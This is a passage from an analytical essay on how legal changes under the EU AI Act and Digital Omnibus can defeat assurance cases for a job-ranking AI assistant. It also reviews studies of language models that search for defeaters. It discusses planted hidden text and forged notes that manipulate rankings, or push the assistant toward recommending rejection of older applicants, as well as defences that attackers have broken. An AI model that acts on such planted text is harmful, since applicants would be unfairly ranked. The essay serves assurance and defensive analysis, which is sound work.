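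From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits placing such a system on the market if the developer intends it to produce this material. It also prohibits doing so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. The 1% figure is now legally relevant because, if attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a regulator could well call that reproducible.

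The European Union explains in a recital that safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. This narrows the question of adequacy but doesn't settle it, because the recital sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

### Why a postponement is different

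The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk requirements. For systems in Annex III, such as the assistant, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Postponing a requirement reduces what the case has to show and does not defeat it. Nobody can breach a requirement before it applies, so C0 does not need C2 in the meantime. The postponement does not make C2 false, because C2 compares the assistant with the standard in Article 15, and the Omnibus did not change that article's wording. A reviewer who attached the new date to C2 as a defeater would block a claim that is as well supported as before.

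The exception is an argument that relies on another party's legal duty. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppose the provider assumed that its supplier would have to agree to this from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Article 25, which defeats that assumption because the supplier can now wait until December 2027.

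Article 111 gives developers of older systems further relief. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and the exemption does not cover the bans. A developer who releases the assistant in 2026 could therefore drop C2 for now and claim that Article 15 does not apply to the assistant.

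An improvement can defeat that claim. If the developer made a repair in 2028 like the earlier one against fake notes, and it counted as a significant change, the repair would end the assistant's exemption even though it made the assistant more robust. The recital does little to clarify which changes count, because one sentence ties the exemption to a design that "remains unchanged" and another only to the absence of a "significant change". The rule gives the developer a reason to leave a known weakness unrepaired, which is an unfortunate effect for a law meant to improve robustness.

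### An interpretation of an open term

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or clarify accuracy's role in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. "Consistent" might mean over time or across uses. An assistant that fails on 0.2% of manipulated applications overall, but on 3% for one kind of job, would meet the first reading more easily than the second.

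"Appropriate" is the term that matters most for C2, and several bodies may interpret it. The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on what EU law means. The Commission is to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. These do not bind the Court, but the amended Act requires member states to take them into account when they lay down and enforce penalties. A national authority may also publish its own view.

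How much an interpretation damages the argument depends partly on who issues it. The regulator's request for separate success rates (D3) only left C2 unsupported, because a court might still accept a single overall rate. Suppose the Court of Justice then rules, in a dispute about another company's product, that an "appropriate" recruitment tool must limit both how often and how far a manipulated candidate can move.

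C1 is still true, but it does not limit how far a candidate can move in the ranking. The lawyers' step from C1 to C2 therefore fails, and this time the developer cannot hope that a higher court will take a different view. C2 is now unsupported, and it may also be false, depending on how far candidates move. For example, C2 is false if the Court allows a move of at most three places and tests show that a successful manipulation usually lifts a candidate from last place to first.

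An interpretation can also help the developer. The Court might hold that even a 5% rate is appropriate where staff read every application. C2 would then have more support than it needs, at least for employers whose staff do this.

### A new category or a new role

A system in one of Annex III's areas can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions in Article 6, such as performing only "a narrow procedural task". A developer might rely on this condition for a tool that converts job applications to a common layout before anyone reads them. The assurance case for the tool would then contain no claim about Article 15.

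The Commission can delete the condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. The tool would then become high-risk without any change to its code. The ranking assistant could not have relied on this exemption if it profiles people, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk. Using personal data to evaluate how well someone would do a job probably counts as profiling.

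The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can amend this threshold, so the presumption could start or stop applying to a model without any retraining.

Under the Omnibus, an AI component in a product no longer counts as a "safety component" if it only assists the user or adds convenience and has no safety aspect, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A component excluded this way may no longer be classed as high-risk.

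Suppose a manufacturer claims that the AI safety component of an industrial robot meets Article 15. Under the Omnibus, that article no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The claim might still be true, but it no longer shows that the robot is lawful. Much of the evidence should carry over, although the manufacturer cannot check this until the new requirements exist.

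A system can also need a new assessment because of a "substantial modification". According to Osborne Clarke's text, this is a change to a system, after its release, that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements.
- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

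The second condition does not require the model to change. The Act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and statements. If the developer starts advertising the assistant for choosing which employees to dismiss, the intended purpose may have changed even though the model has not. One could argue that an advertisement is not a change "to an AI system" and so cannot be a substantial modification. But the assurance case would still have a problem, because its evidence would concern job applicants and the intended purpose would now include existing staff.

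Companies can also change roles. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, generally becomes the provider. If a staffing agency sells the unchanged assistant under its own brand, the developer is no longer the provider of that version, and the agency needs its own assurance case.

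The agency cannot simply adopt C0. For example, the assumption that applicants cannot try out the assistant first may not hold on the agency's website. The Omnibus does require the original developer to help by supplying technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. A list of unresolved defeaters seems to be the kind of information the agency should ask for.

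A takeover can change who supervises the assistant. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions do not cover recruitment. If the model's supplier bought the assistant's developer, supervision would move from a national authority to the AI Office. The requirements of Article 15 would stay the same, but a legal opinion based on the national authority's interpretation of them would carry less weight.

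### A change in accepted proof

The developer can argue for C2 from a harmonised standard, rather than from the text of Article 15 alone, if the standard covers the same requirements. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then accepts. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

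C2 could then rest on the premises that the assistant follows the standard and that the standard covers the relevant part of Article 15. If the Commission withdrew its acceptance, the presumption would no longer support C2, though C2 would not become false. The withdrawal would be an undercutting defeater, and the developer would have to go back to arguing from the article itself. The second premise can also fail. For example, a standard written for small changes to images might not cover hidden text in résumés.

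The standards are still late. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked for them, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. More than 14 months after that date, the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements, citing the delay in the standards as one reason. Developers who prepared for the original date could not count on a finished set of standards, so C2 depended on their lawyers' judgement.

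Once the standards are published, they may cast doubt on assurance cases made without them. For example, if the cybersecurity standard requires testing with attacks that adapt to the defence, a developer who tested with a fixed set of attacks has not broken the law just by using another method. But an authority would have good reason to ask why a weaker test should be enough, and the old opinion might not explain this.

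The Omnibus also points to another kind of proof, under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under the Act and meets its conditions is treated as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. If resistance to planted text counts as cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues' reading suggests, that declaration could support C2. It would not add evidence for C1, because a legal presumption cannot reduce the number of rankings that manipulation changes.

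An older rule in the AI Act similarly accepts certificates issued under the EU Cybersecurity Act, so far as they cover the requirements. Nolte and colleagues see a mismatch, because the Cybersecurity Act counts unintentional causes of harm as part of cybersecurity, whereas the AI Act assigns them to robustness. A developer who used such a certificate to support C2 would need to check whether it addresses cybersecurity or robustness in the AI Act's sense.

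The law accepts some proof only temporarily. Until machinery law has its own standards or specifications for AI, a manufacturer can gain a presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act. This presumption ends when the machinery versions arrive, so the manufacturer can foresee the defeater but not its date.

For some products, a missing standard can also change who must check the system. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If the product includes high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts) covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If one of those standards lost its status, the manufacturer's own assessment might no longer be enough, even if every test result was correct.

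Codes of practice for general-purpose models carry less legal weight than harmonised standards. The European Union states in a recital that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. An assurance case therefore overstates its legal support if it treats a supplier's signing of a code as equivalent to following a harmonised standard.

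### A new jurisdiction

The Act can apply to a developer who has never sold anything in Europe, because Article 2 covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Suppose a Canadian developer states in its assurance case, as context, that only employers outside the EU use its assistant. One of those employers then opens an office in Lisbon and uses the assistant, on a server in Toronto, to rank applicants for jobs there. The context is no longer accurate, and the case contains no claim about Article 15.

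Legal requirements can also change when a system is used in another EU country. The AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. For example, a country might require a person to read every application that a ranking tool places in the bottom half. Whether such a law could cover job applicants would depend on how the country and the courts define a worker.

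If a country added an extra rule for employers, C2 would remain true there, since Article 15 would not have changed. But C0 would be unsupported in that country until the developer showed that employers followed the rule. The word "lawful" in C0 therefore needs a list of countries, just as C1 needs a list of the kinds of job it covers.

### The date from which a change counts

An amendment usually binds from a date that the legislators set. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 15 would have begun to apply to systems like the assistant. The new bans apply from 2 December, which gives the developer of the image generator about four months to repair its safeguards. The ban does not apply retroactively to the developer's conduct in October.

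When the Court of Justice interprets a rule, it normally explains what the rule has meant since it took effect, so the interpretation also applies to earlier conduct. If the Court ruled in 2029 that "appropriate" includes a limit on how far candidates move, it would be stating what Article 15 had required since December 2027. A developer bound by the article throughout that period would learn that the legal support for its assurance case had been inadequate from the start.

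The Court can limit this effect, but rarely does. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), a case about equal pay for men and women, it decided that most workers could not use its ruling to claim pay for earlier periods, partly because many employers had misunderstood the law in good faith. A developer should not assume that the Court would limit a ruling in the same way.

*Changing Legal Systems: Legal Abrogations and Annulments in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) addresses a related problem, how to represent two ways of removing a legal rule. Abrogation ends a rule for the future, while annulment removes it retroactively, in the simplest case as if it had never existed. Deleting the rule from a database of laws cannot represent this difference, because the rule is missing afterwards either way.

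Governatori and Rotolo therefore use two timelines. One tracks versions of the legal system, and the other tracks when the rules in each version apply. In a simplified notation, let A(v, t) mean that, under the law as it stands at time v, a rule applies to conduct at time t. Suppose the rule takes effect in January and either abrogation or annulment removes it in June.

| Statement | After abrogation | After annulment |
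|---|---|---|
| A(March, March): under the law as it stood in March, the rule applied to conduct in March | True | True |
| A(July, March): under the law as it stands in July, the rule applied to conduct in March | True | False |
| A(July, July): under the law as it stands in July, the rule applies to conduct in July | False | False |

Only the middle row differs. This matters for the job-application case because annulment can also reinstate a duty that had been lifted. Suppose the Commission took recruitment tools out of Annex III in 2028, the developer dropped C2, and the Court annulled the Commission's decision in 2030. Article 15 did not bind the developer in 2029 under the law as it stood that year, but it did under the law as it stands after the annulment.

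The same two timelines can represent an interpretation by the Court, although the text of the rule then stays in place and only its meaning for the earlier dates changes. After an ordinary amendment, the developer needs support for C2 from the new date. After an annulment or an interpretation, it also has to check whether the assistant it sold in earlier years was lawful, and the evidence for that may concern a version that nobody runs any more.

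## How do technical and legal defeaters differ, and what of the mixed cases?

A change in the law can defeat the claim that a model's robustness is adequate or lawful, even though it does not make the model less robust. A new attack may push changed rankings above the 1% limit in C1 even if Article 15 has not changed.

Either kind can leave C0, the top claim, unsupported. The table compares them in other respects.

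| | Technical defeater | Legal defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it can reach | The test record (M1), the side-claim that the tests are representative (R1), C1, and the side-claim that 1% is good enough | C2, any other legal claim, and the side-claim that 1% is good enough |
| What establishes it | Tests, logs and attacks that other people can repeat | Statutes, rulings and guidance, and arguments about what they mean |
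| Who can settle it | Nobody finally, since a better test can overturn any result | Ultimately a court |
| When it takes effect | When the attack, update or new use begins, or from the start if the tests had a gap | On the date legislators set, or, for an interpretation, usually from when the rule first applied |
| Whether one can foresee it | Often the general kind, rarely the details or the date | Usually for legislation, less so for the content of a ruling |
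| What repairs it | A changed assistant, a new test or a narrower claim | A new legal opinion, different proof, a changed assistant or withdrawal from a market |

### Reach and repair

The law can leave C1 unsupported, even though it cannot make C1 false. Suppose a court orders the developer to delete the 1,000 applications it collected from employers for its second test, along with the results. The assistant is as robust as before, but under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues a measured claim is true only if its evidence is present. M1 therefore becomes unsupported, and so does C1.

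If the developer also has to withdraw a filter that it trained on those applications, the assistant does become easier to manipulate. The missing filter is then the defeater of C1, although the ruling caused the withdrawal. A reviewer should treat that defeater as technical, because a new filter would remove it whether or not the ruling stood.

A legal defeater may also need technical work. In D3, the regulator asked for a separate success rate for each known kind of manipulation. Lawyers can decide whether that guidance applies, but they cannot supply the tests. To show that the rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence for each of nine kinds, the developer would need 299 clean results per kind, or 2,691 in all. A single overall rate would have needed only 299.

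### Authority and foresight

An engineer who distrusts a test can run a better one, but a developer has to comply with the Court of Justice's reading of Article 15 even if lawyers argue that it is wrong.

Official opinions from bodies below the Court carry less weight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets some concepts that decide whether a system is high-risk. In *AI Act Update*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the guidelines to influence regulators although they are "not strictly binding". As with D3, a conflict with such guidelines may leave a legal claim unsupported but does not make it false.

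Legislation is easier to foresee than an attack, but its dates are unreliable. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a note from the Irish law firm William Fry, observes that the EU's postponement left the substance of the high-risk obligations almost unchanged. A developer who had prepared for August 2026 was therefore right about the content but 16 months early. Developers often can't foresee either the content or the timing of an attack. The developer could have guessed that applicants would find something new to hide in their files, but probably not that it would be a forged copy of the assistant's own notes.

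### A new attack and the state of the art

Technical and legal defeaters are harder to separate where the law itself refers to technical facts. Article 8 of the AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, requires high-risk systems to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 "taking into account" their intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The level of robustness that counts as "appropriate" can therefore rise without any action by a legislature or a court.

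How quickly it rises depends on what "state of the art" means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks two European bodies to write standards for high-risk AI, explains the term as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that the field accepts as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental. Caballero Cuevas (2025), in *The principles for interpreting the requirements for high-risk AI systems*, reads Article 8 the same way and adds that the requirements should evolve with the technology. (That commentary cites a draft of the Commission's decision, so it is not independent support for the definition.)

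On this definition, the standard in Article 15 rises when a way of testing for an attack, or of stopping it, becomes accepted practice. Publishing the attack does not raise it by itself. If researchers describe the forged notes in a paper before the developer has tested for them, R1 is immediately in doubt, but C2 is not.

Article 9 takes effect sooner than Article 15 in this case. The forged notes are now a known risk, so once the Act's requirements apply, the developer has to estimate and address that risk, even if the field has not agreed on a defence.

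Suppose that two years later, most recruitment software removes hidden text before ranking applicants. A developer without such a filter might still keep changed rankings at 0.8%, so C1 would be true, but its competitors now manage 0.1%. The lawyers' old opinion that 1% is appropriate would no longer be enough to show that it is. This is a legal defeater of the step beneath C2, although it rests on a technical fact about what competent developers normally do. One discovery has produced two defeaters, two years apart, and resolving the first would not have resolved the second.

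The state-of-the-art clause can also help the developer. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the published defences they tested. If no available defence holds against a determined attacker, a regulator can hardly fault the developer for lacking one. But Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, so the lack of a secure alternative does not justify a tool that rejects applicants unread.

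It is less clear which date counts. The Commission's definition refers to capability "at a given time", which could be the day of release or the day a regulator inspects the system. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, and the evolving interpretation that Caballero Cuevas favours points towards the later date. A developer who met the standards of 2027 at release and is inspected in 2030 would argue for the release date.

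### Harmful output that a later guardrail stops

Suppose that 40 times in a month, planted text makes the assistant recommend rejecting every applicant over 50. A final filter catches the recommendation each time, so no employer sees it.

Momcilovic and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers events that lead to certain kinds of harm, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Age discrimination in hiring could qualify, but nobody has suffered it in this case. Momcilovic and colleagues likewise infer that an incident generally does not become serious if something prevents its effect, however bad the effect might have been. They leave open whether repeated near misses could prove deficient risk management.

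The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives some reason for taking the repetition seriously. One stated aim of incident reporting is to warn authorities early of "potentially harmful patterns", and 40 blocked recommendations look like a pattern. But this aim does not extend the reporting duty beyond serious incidents. The duty also will not apply to systems like the assistant until 2 December 2027, according to the Latvian central bank's web page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

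Article 9 supports a stronger argument. It requires the developer to evaluate risks that emerge from data on actual use, and the filter's log is such data.

The developer can answer that the log records a guardrail working, but the record is rather short. If the filter has stopped 40 out of 40 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the proportion it misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%. At 40 attempts a month, a filter that missed 7% would let nearly three through every month. The earlier guardrails also failed 40 times, which counts against any claim that the assistant has several effective layers of protection.

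Repeated failures alone seem weak evidence of deficient risk management, because a developer who builds several layers of guardrails expects some of them to fail. Inaction would be stronger evidence, and a regulator could reasonably complain if nobody had read the log for a year. If the developer had investigated the first few cases and started improving the earlier guardrails, the log would be evidence that its risk management works.

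Engineers can establish how often the recommendation appeared and what anyone did about it, but whether that amounts to a deficiency is a legal question. The defeater applies to the claim about Article 9 that C0 needs. It does not affect C1 or C2, because no ranking changed and neither claim concerns Article 9.

### A system that meets the standard and is easy to attack

The Commission's standardisation request allows standards to specify technologies, processes or methods. A process standard might require the developer to keep a list of known ways to hide text and test against each one. An assistant could pass all of these tests even if a passage hidden in a way that isn't on the list changed the ranking 40% of the time.

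Lee and colleagues describe compliance with a recognised framework as a proxy for acceptable safety. Such an argument infers that the risk is acceptable because the developer followed the framework. The quality of the proxy depends on the field. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software can define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models.

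Standards also go out of date. According to *Recital 121*, they are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art", but new attacks can appear while a committee is still writing them.

The European Commission's *Article 82* page reproduces the Act's rule for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. When a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, finds such a system, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The Commission reviews the authority's measure and decides whether it was justified.

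Suppose an authority makes such an order about the job-application assistant because of the unlisted passage. C2 may still be true, and the authority may even agree. But the developer can't lawfully ignore the order, so C0 loses its support. The case relied on the assumption that a system that meets the Act's requirements may stay on the market as it is, and Article 82 makes that assumption false. A new filter might remove the risk, but the developer would have to build it by the authority's deadline.

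### Is it only a changed context?

One objection is that "legal defeater" is just another name for a change in context. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists three kinds of residual doubt that Bloomfield and Rushby recognise: doubts about the logic of the argument, about its evidence, and about reasoning steps that are valid but unsound in the context of use. The paper tentatively adds "contextual doubt", which arises from external factors outside the developer's control that significantly affect the system's safety. It relates this doubt to the conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely.

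A statute is an external factor that the developer does not control. On this view, a change in the law makes an assumption about the system's surroundings false, just as an employer does by using the assistant for a new kind of job. Legal defeaters would then not need a separate category.

The objection is right about the logic. D1, the doubt about unrepresentative tests, and D3, the doubt about the regulator's guidance, both left their targets unsupported, and the calculation did not depend on which was the legal defeater.

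But the definition of contextual doubt does not fit changes in the law well, because it covers factors that affect safety, and a new statute does not change how safe the assistant is. Including legal changes would require widening the definition to anything that affects the claims. Even then, the category would group new statutes with new attackers, and a reviewer would have to separate them again to know whom to ask. The paper's checklist of defeaters includes the unknown capabilities of attackers but not changes in the law.

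A defender of the distinction can also reply that technical and legal defeaters differ in authority, timing and remedy. The difference in authority is the most convincing. An employer's decision about how to use the assistant only changes the facts, while a court decides what the law requires given those facts, and its ruling cannot be overturned by measurement.

Technical and legal defeaters differ less in timing than they seem to. Both a ruling and the discovery of a gap in the tests can affect earlier years, since the gap shows that C1 never had proper support. They still differ in that an annulment can change whether last year's conduct was lawful, but nothing can change what the assistant did last year. The reply is weakest on remedy, because D3 may require 2,691 tests, while narrowing a claim may resolve a technical defeater.

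A better reply is based on interpretation. Although "changed context" describes an amendment well, it is a poor description of a ruling. When the Court explains what "appropriate" has meant since Article 15 took effect, the legal context has not changed. The developer's lawyers misunderstood it, much as an engineer might misread a test result.

The label "legal" is worth keeping because developers can use it to identify who can settle a defeater and from what date it counts. Legal defeaters are not a new logical type alongside rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters.

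### One case or two

Momcilovic and colleagues want assurance cases that cover both robustness and compliance. Their companion paper, *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, warns that developers may otherwise duplicate work and still be unsure whether their systems are robust or compliant. It lists 17 requirements, 12 from the AI Act and five from research. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, while the requirement to keep the coverage of detected and prevented attacks above a set threshold comes from research. A developer needs both, because the Act doesn't specify a number for robustness, and a threshold from research has no legal force on its own.

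Car makers already use safety cases to show that they follow a standard. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) cites ISO 26262, a functional safety standard, as an example and adds that the newer ISO 21434 requires arguments about cybersecurity. Article 8 of the AI Act lets makers of some regulated products include the Act's testing and documentation in procedures that other EU product laws already require. Doing so is optional and concerns paperwork more than the structure of an argument.

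*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes product arguments for automated vehicles, which appeal directly to the vehicle's features, from conformance arguments, which concern voluntary standards, and compliance arguments, which concern the law. It separates the last two because the law is mandatory, whereas a developer first has to identify which standards are relevant. All three belong to one overall safety argument, so the paper supports separate branches of one case more than separate cases.

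In a combined case, compliance may replace direct evidence. Lee and colleagues allow arguments from compliance as one type among several, but an author under time pressure may offer a certificate instead of a needed test. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because standards are static and safety cases have to change. A legal branch might similarly make a combined case harder to change, since people are reluctant to alter an argument that an auditor has approved.

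Two linked cases look better for the job-application developer if it sells in several countries. The argument for C1 would be much the same in Lisbon and Toronto, provided applicants there use similar tricks. Each country could have its own legal case that refers to C1, and a ruling in one country would not block the others. The developer could also show outside researchers the technical case without handing over its lawyers' advice.

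But separate cases can become inconsistent. Suppose the engineers relax C1 to 2% after a model update while the legal opinion still concerns 1%. Each case would be sound by itself, but together they would no longer support C0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests checking that the assumptions of related safety cases are compatible. Here the link between the cases should state the promised rate, the version of the assistant and its permitted uses, and any change to these should leave the legal claim unsupported until a lawyer has reviewed it.

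Someone also has to be responsible for C0 itself. A small developer with one product in one country would gain little from two cases and could keep the technical and legal arguments as separate branches of a single case.

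## How are defeaters found, and when has the search gone far enough?

The people who write an assurance case are badly placed to find its defeaters. The developer of the job-application assistant wants to release it, so its engineers will tend to look for evidence for C1, the 1% limit on changed rankings. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this motivated reasoning and recommends giving other people the opposite motive. The engineers then need not be impartial, just as a defence lawyer need not be when a prosecutor argues the other side.

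Assurance 2.0 has rules for calculating what a defeater affects, but they help only after somebody has raised the defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues call systematic search for defeaters an important topic and leave it to a separate document.

### People who search

The 2025 paper sets out the search in stages:

1. The organisation assembles a team with varied expertise to write the case.
2. The team holds regular sessions to attack its own argument.
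3. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to write the case, look for more defeaters.
4. Outsiders do the same. They may be evaluation companies, government agencies or independent researchers.

After each round of criticism the team repairs the argument, which should save the outsiders from spending their time on obvious faults.

These sessions red-team the argument rather than the assistant. Red-teaming the assistant means planting text and watching the ranking. In these sessions, participants instead ask why anyone should think the 1,000 test applications resemble real ones, which is how the reviewer came to raise D1, the doubt about a missing kind of manipulation. A developer needs both kinds of red-teaming, because a team that only attacks the assistant may run thousands of tests without asking whether C1 measures the right thing.

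In a pre-mortem, the team supposes that the case has already failed and looks for the most likely reason. The developer's engineers might imagine a news report next year about applicants who bought a ready-made passage online, and work back to the assumption that no such passage was in circulation. Checklists help people remember familiar problems. The checklist in the 2025 paper includes circular reasoning and groupthink, but neither it nor the seven-category taxonomy of Gohar and colleagues includes changes in the law.

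For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All 19 relied on review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Five described a stricter review, in which the reviewer checks at each reasoning step whether the premises support the conclusion. This looks like the best way to find undercutting defeaters, since a reviewer who checks only the test report will probably find nothing wrong with it.

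One interviewee's company had written safety cases for several releases before it first tried raising doubts systematically. It then found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. The 2025 paper similarly reports that outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered it might launch a missile inadvertently. Both stories are encouraging, but neither compares the results with those of an equally long search by another method. The interviewers also recruited from their own professional networks, which may have favoured people who like defeaters.

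Legal review is largely missing from this literature. The 2025 paper lists security experts, safety engineers and AI experts as the minimum team for its example, but does not mention a lawyer. For the job-application case, a lawyer who did not write the opinion beneath C2 (the claim about Article 15) could argue the other side, as a regulator or a rejected applicant would, using the five kinds of legal change described earlier, from new duties to new jurisdictions, as a checklist. Engineers should attend, because finding some defeaters requires both legal and technical knowledge. For example, an engineer may know that the last filter stopped 40 discriminatory recommendations in a month, but only the lawyer may realise that this is relevant to Article 9.

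### Language models that search

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could find defeaters that engineers had already recorded. They took 61 claims, with 103 known defeaters, from a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and six claims, with 20 known defeaters, about a small drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time and told it to act as an expert safety analyst, but gave it no examples or description of the system. Two researchers then judged how well its answers matched the known defeaters.

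In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. When the researchers asked for more defeaters of the battery claims, it produced five reasonable ones they had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging outside interference, such as bird attacks, which do happen.

In the 17 misses, the model tended not to question a claim's unwritten assumptions. For example, one claim stated that the collider's protection system would react to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The engineers had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model had not. This is a serious weakness for a robustness case, because R1, the side-claim that the tests resemble real manipulation, is often an unwritten assumption.

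GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, did worse on a different measure. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave it nine fragments of assurance cases, eight from the CERN case and one about air traffic control. They varied whether the prompt included an example and whether it included background on the system. Two assessors rated each answer from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

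| Prompt | Average rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No example, no background | 4.72 |
| One example, no background | 2.94 |
| No example, with background | 4.00 |
| One example, with background | 3.89 |

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues call the quality of their results "relatively moderate". In a thesis on the same work, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) calls the model's proficiency "effective", which is hard to reconcile with a best average of 2.94.

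The two studies are compatible because *CoDefeater* measured how many known defeaters the model found, while the York University study measured how reasonable the model's suggestions were. A model that makes many suggestions can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *CoDefeater* did report redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but its match rates do not count the suggestions an engineer would have to discard.

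*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) comes closer to measuring usefulness. Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters for the CERN case and for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% could not be fixed. Eight practitioners then used the tool on assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to them. About 23% of the defeaters in that trial came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, which is a good reason to use both.

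Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because an invented defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence. That is true of each suggestion on its own, but engineers who reject two suggestions out of three may start to reject good ones, and a team may take a model's long list as a sign that the search is complete. In Assurance 2.0, an invented defeater also blocks the top claim until someone deals with it.

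It is also hard to tell which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the ratings of two of the reviewers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa was 0.44. When the reviewers rated the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, compared with about 57% expected by chance.

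Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to do the rating instead, and report an average F1 score of 0.84 for their preferred one. (F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of right answers found, and 1 is perfect.) They appear to have counted a rating as correct if it matched either reviewer, and the test set consisted of defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed. Against one reviewer at a time, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings. Rohlinger and colleagues conclude that automated ratings reduce subjectivity, but a classifier that gives nearly every defeater the top mark is not much use for sorting good defeaters from bad, even if it is consistent.

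*LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review entire assurance cases drawn in GSN, a task it describes as new.

All the figures above for generated defeaters come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Even the 2026 paper rates defeaters that GPT-4 produced for a 2024 study. Current models are far more capable, so these results do not show what they would miss. A developer could find out by removing the known defeaters from one of its own unpublished cases and counting how many a current model recovers. Using an unpublished case makes it less likely that the model saw the material in training, which the York team could not rule out for GPT-4 Turbo.

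Many of the known defeaters in the CERN case are physical failures, such as a loss of power or a damaged connection. Even a better model may match these using information about how machines fail, without being able to find a flaw in an argument. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a warning by the safety researcher Patrick Graydon that people have redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, and that a generic search for them may not replace safety analysis.

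None of these studies, which covered a particle collider, a cruise control, a drone battery and air traffic control, tested legal defeaters. Viger lists regulatory change as a reason to update an assurance case, but he evaluated defeaters only for technical systems. Success with technical defeaters may not carry over to legal ones, because a model trained before July 2026 would not know about the Digital Omnibus on AI unless it could look it up. Legal defeaters also often undermine unwritten premises, such as the assumption that the legal claims cover every duty.

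### When to stop searching

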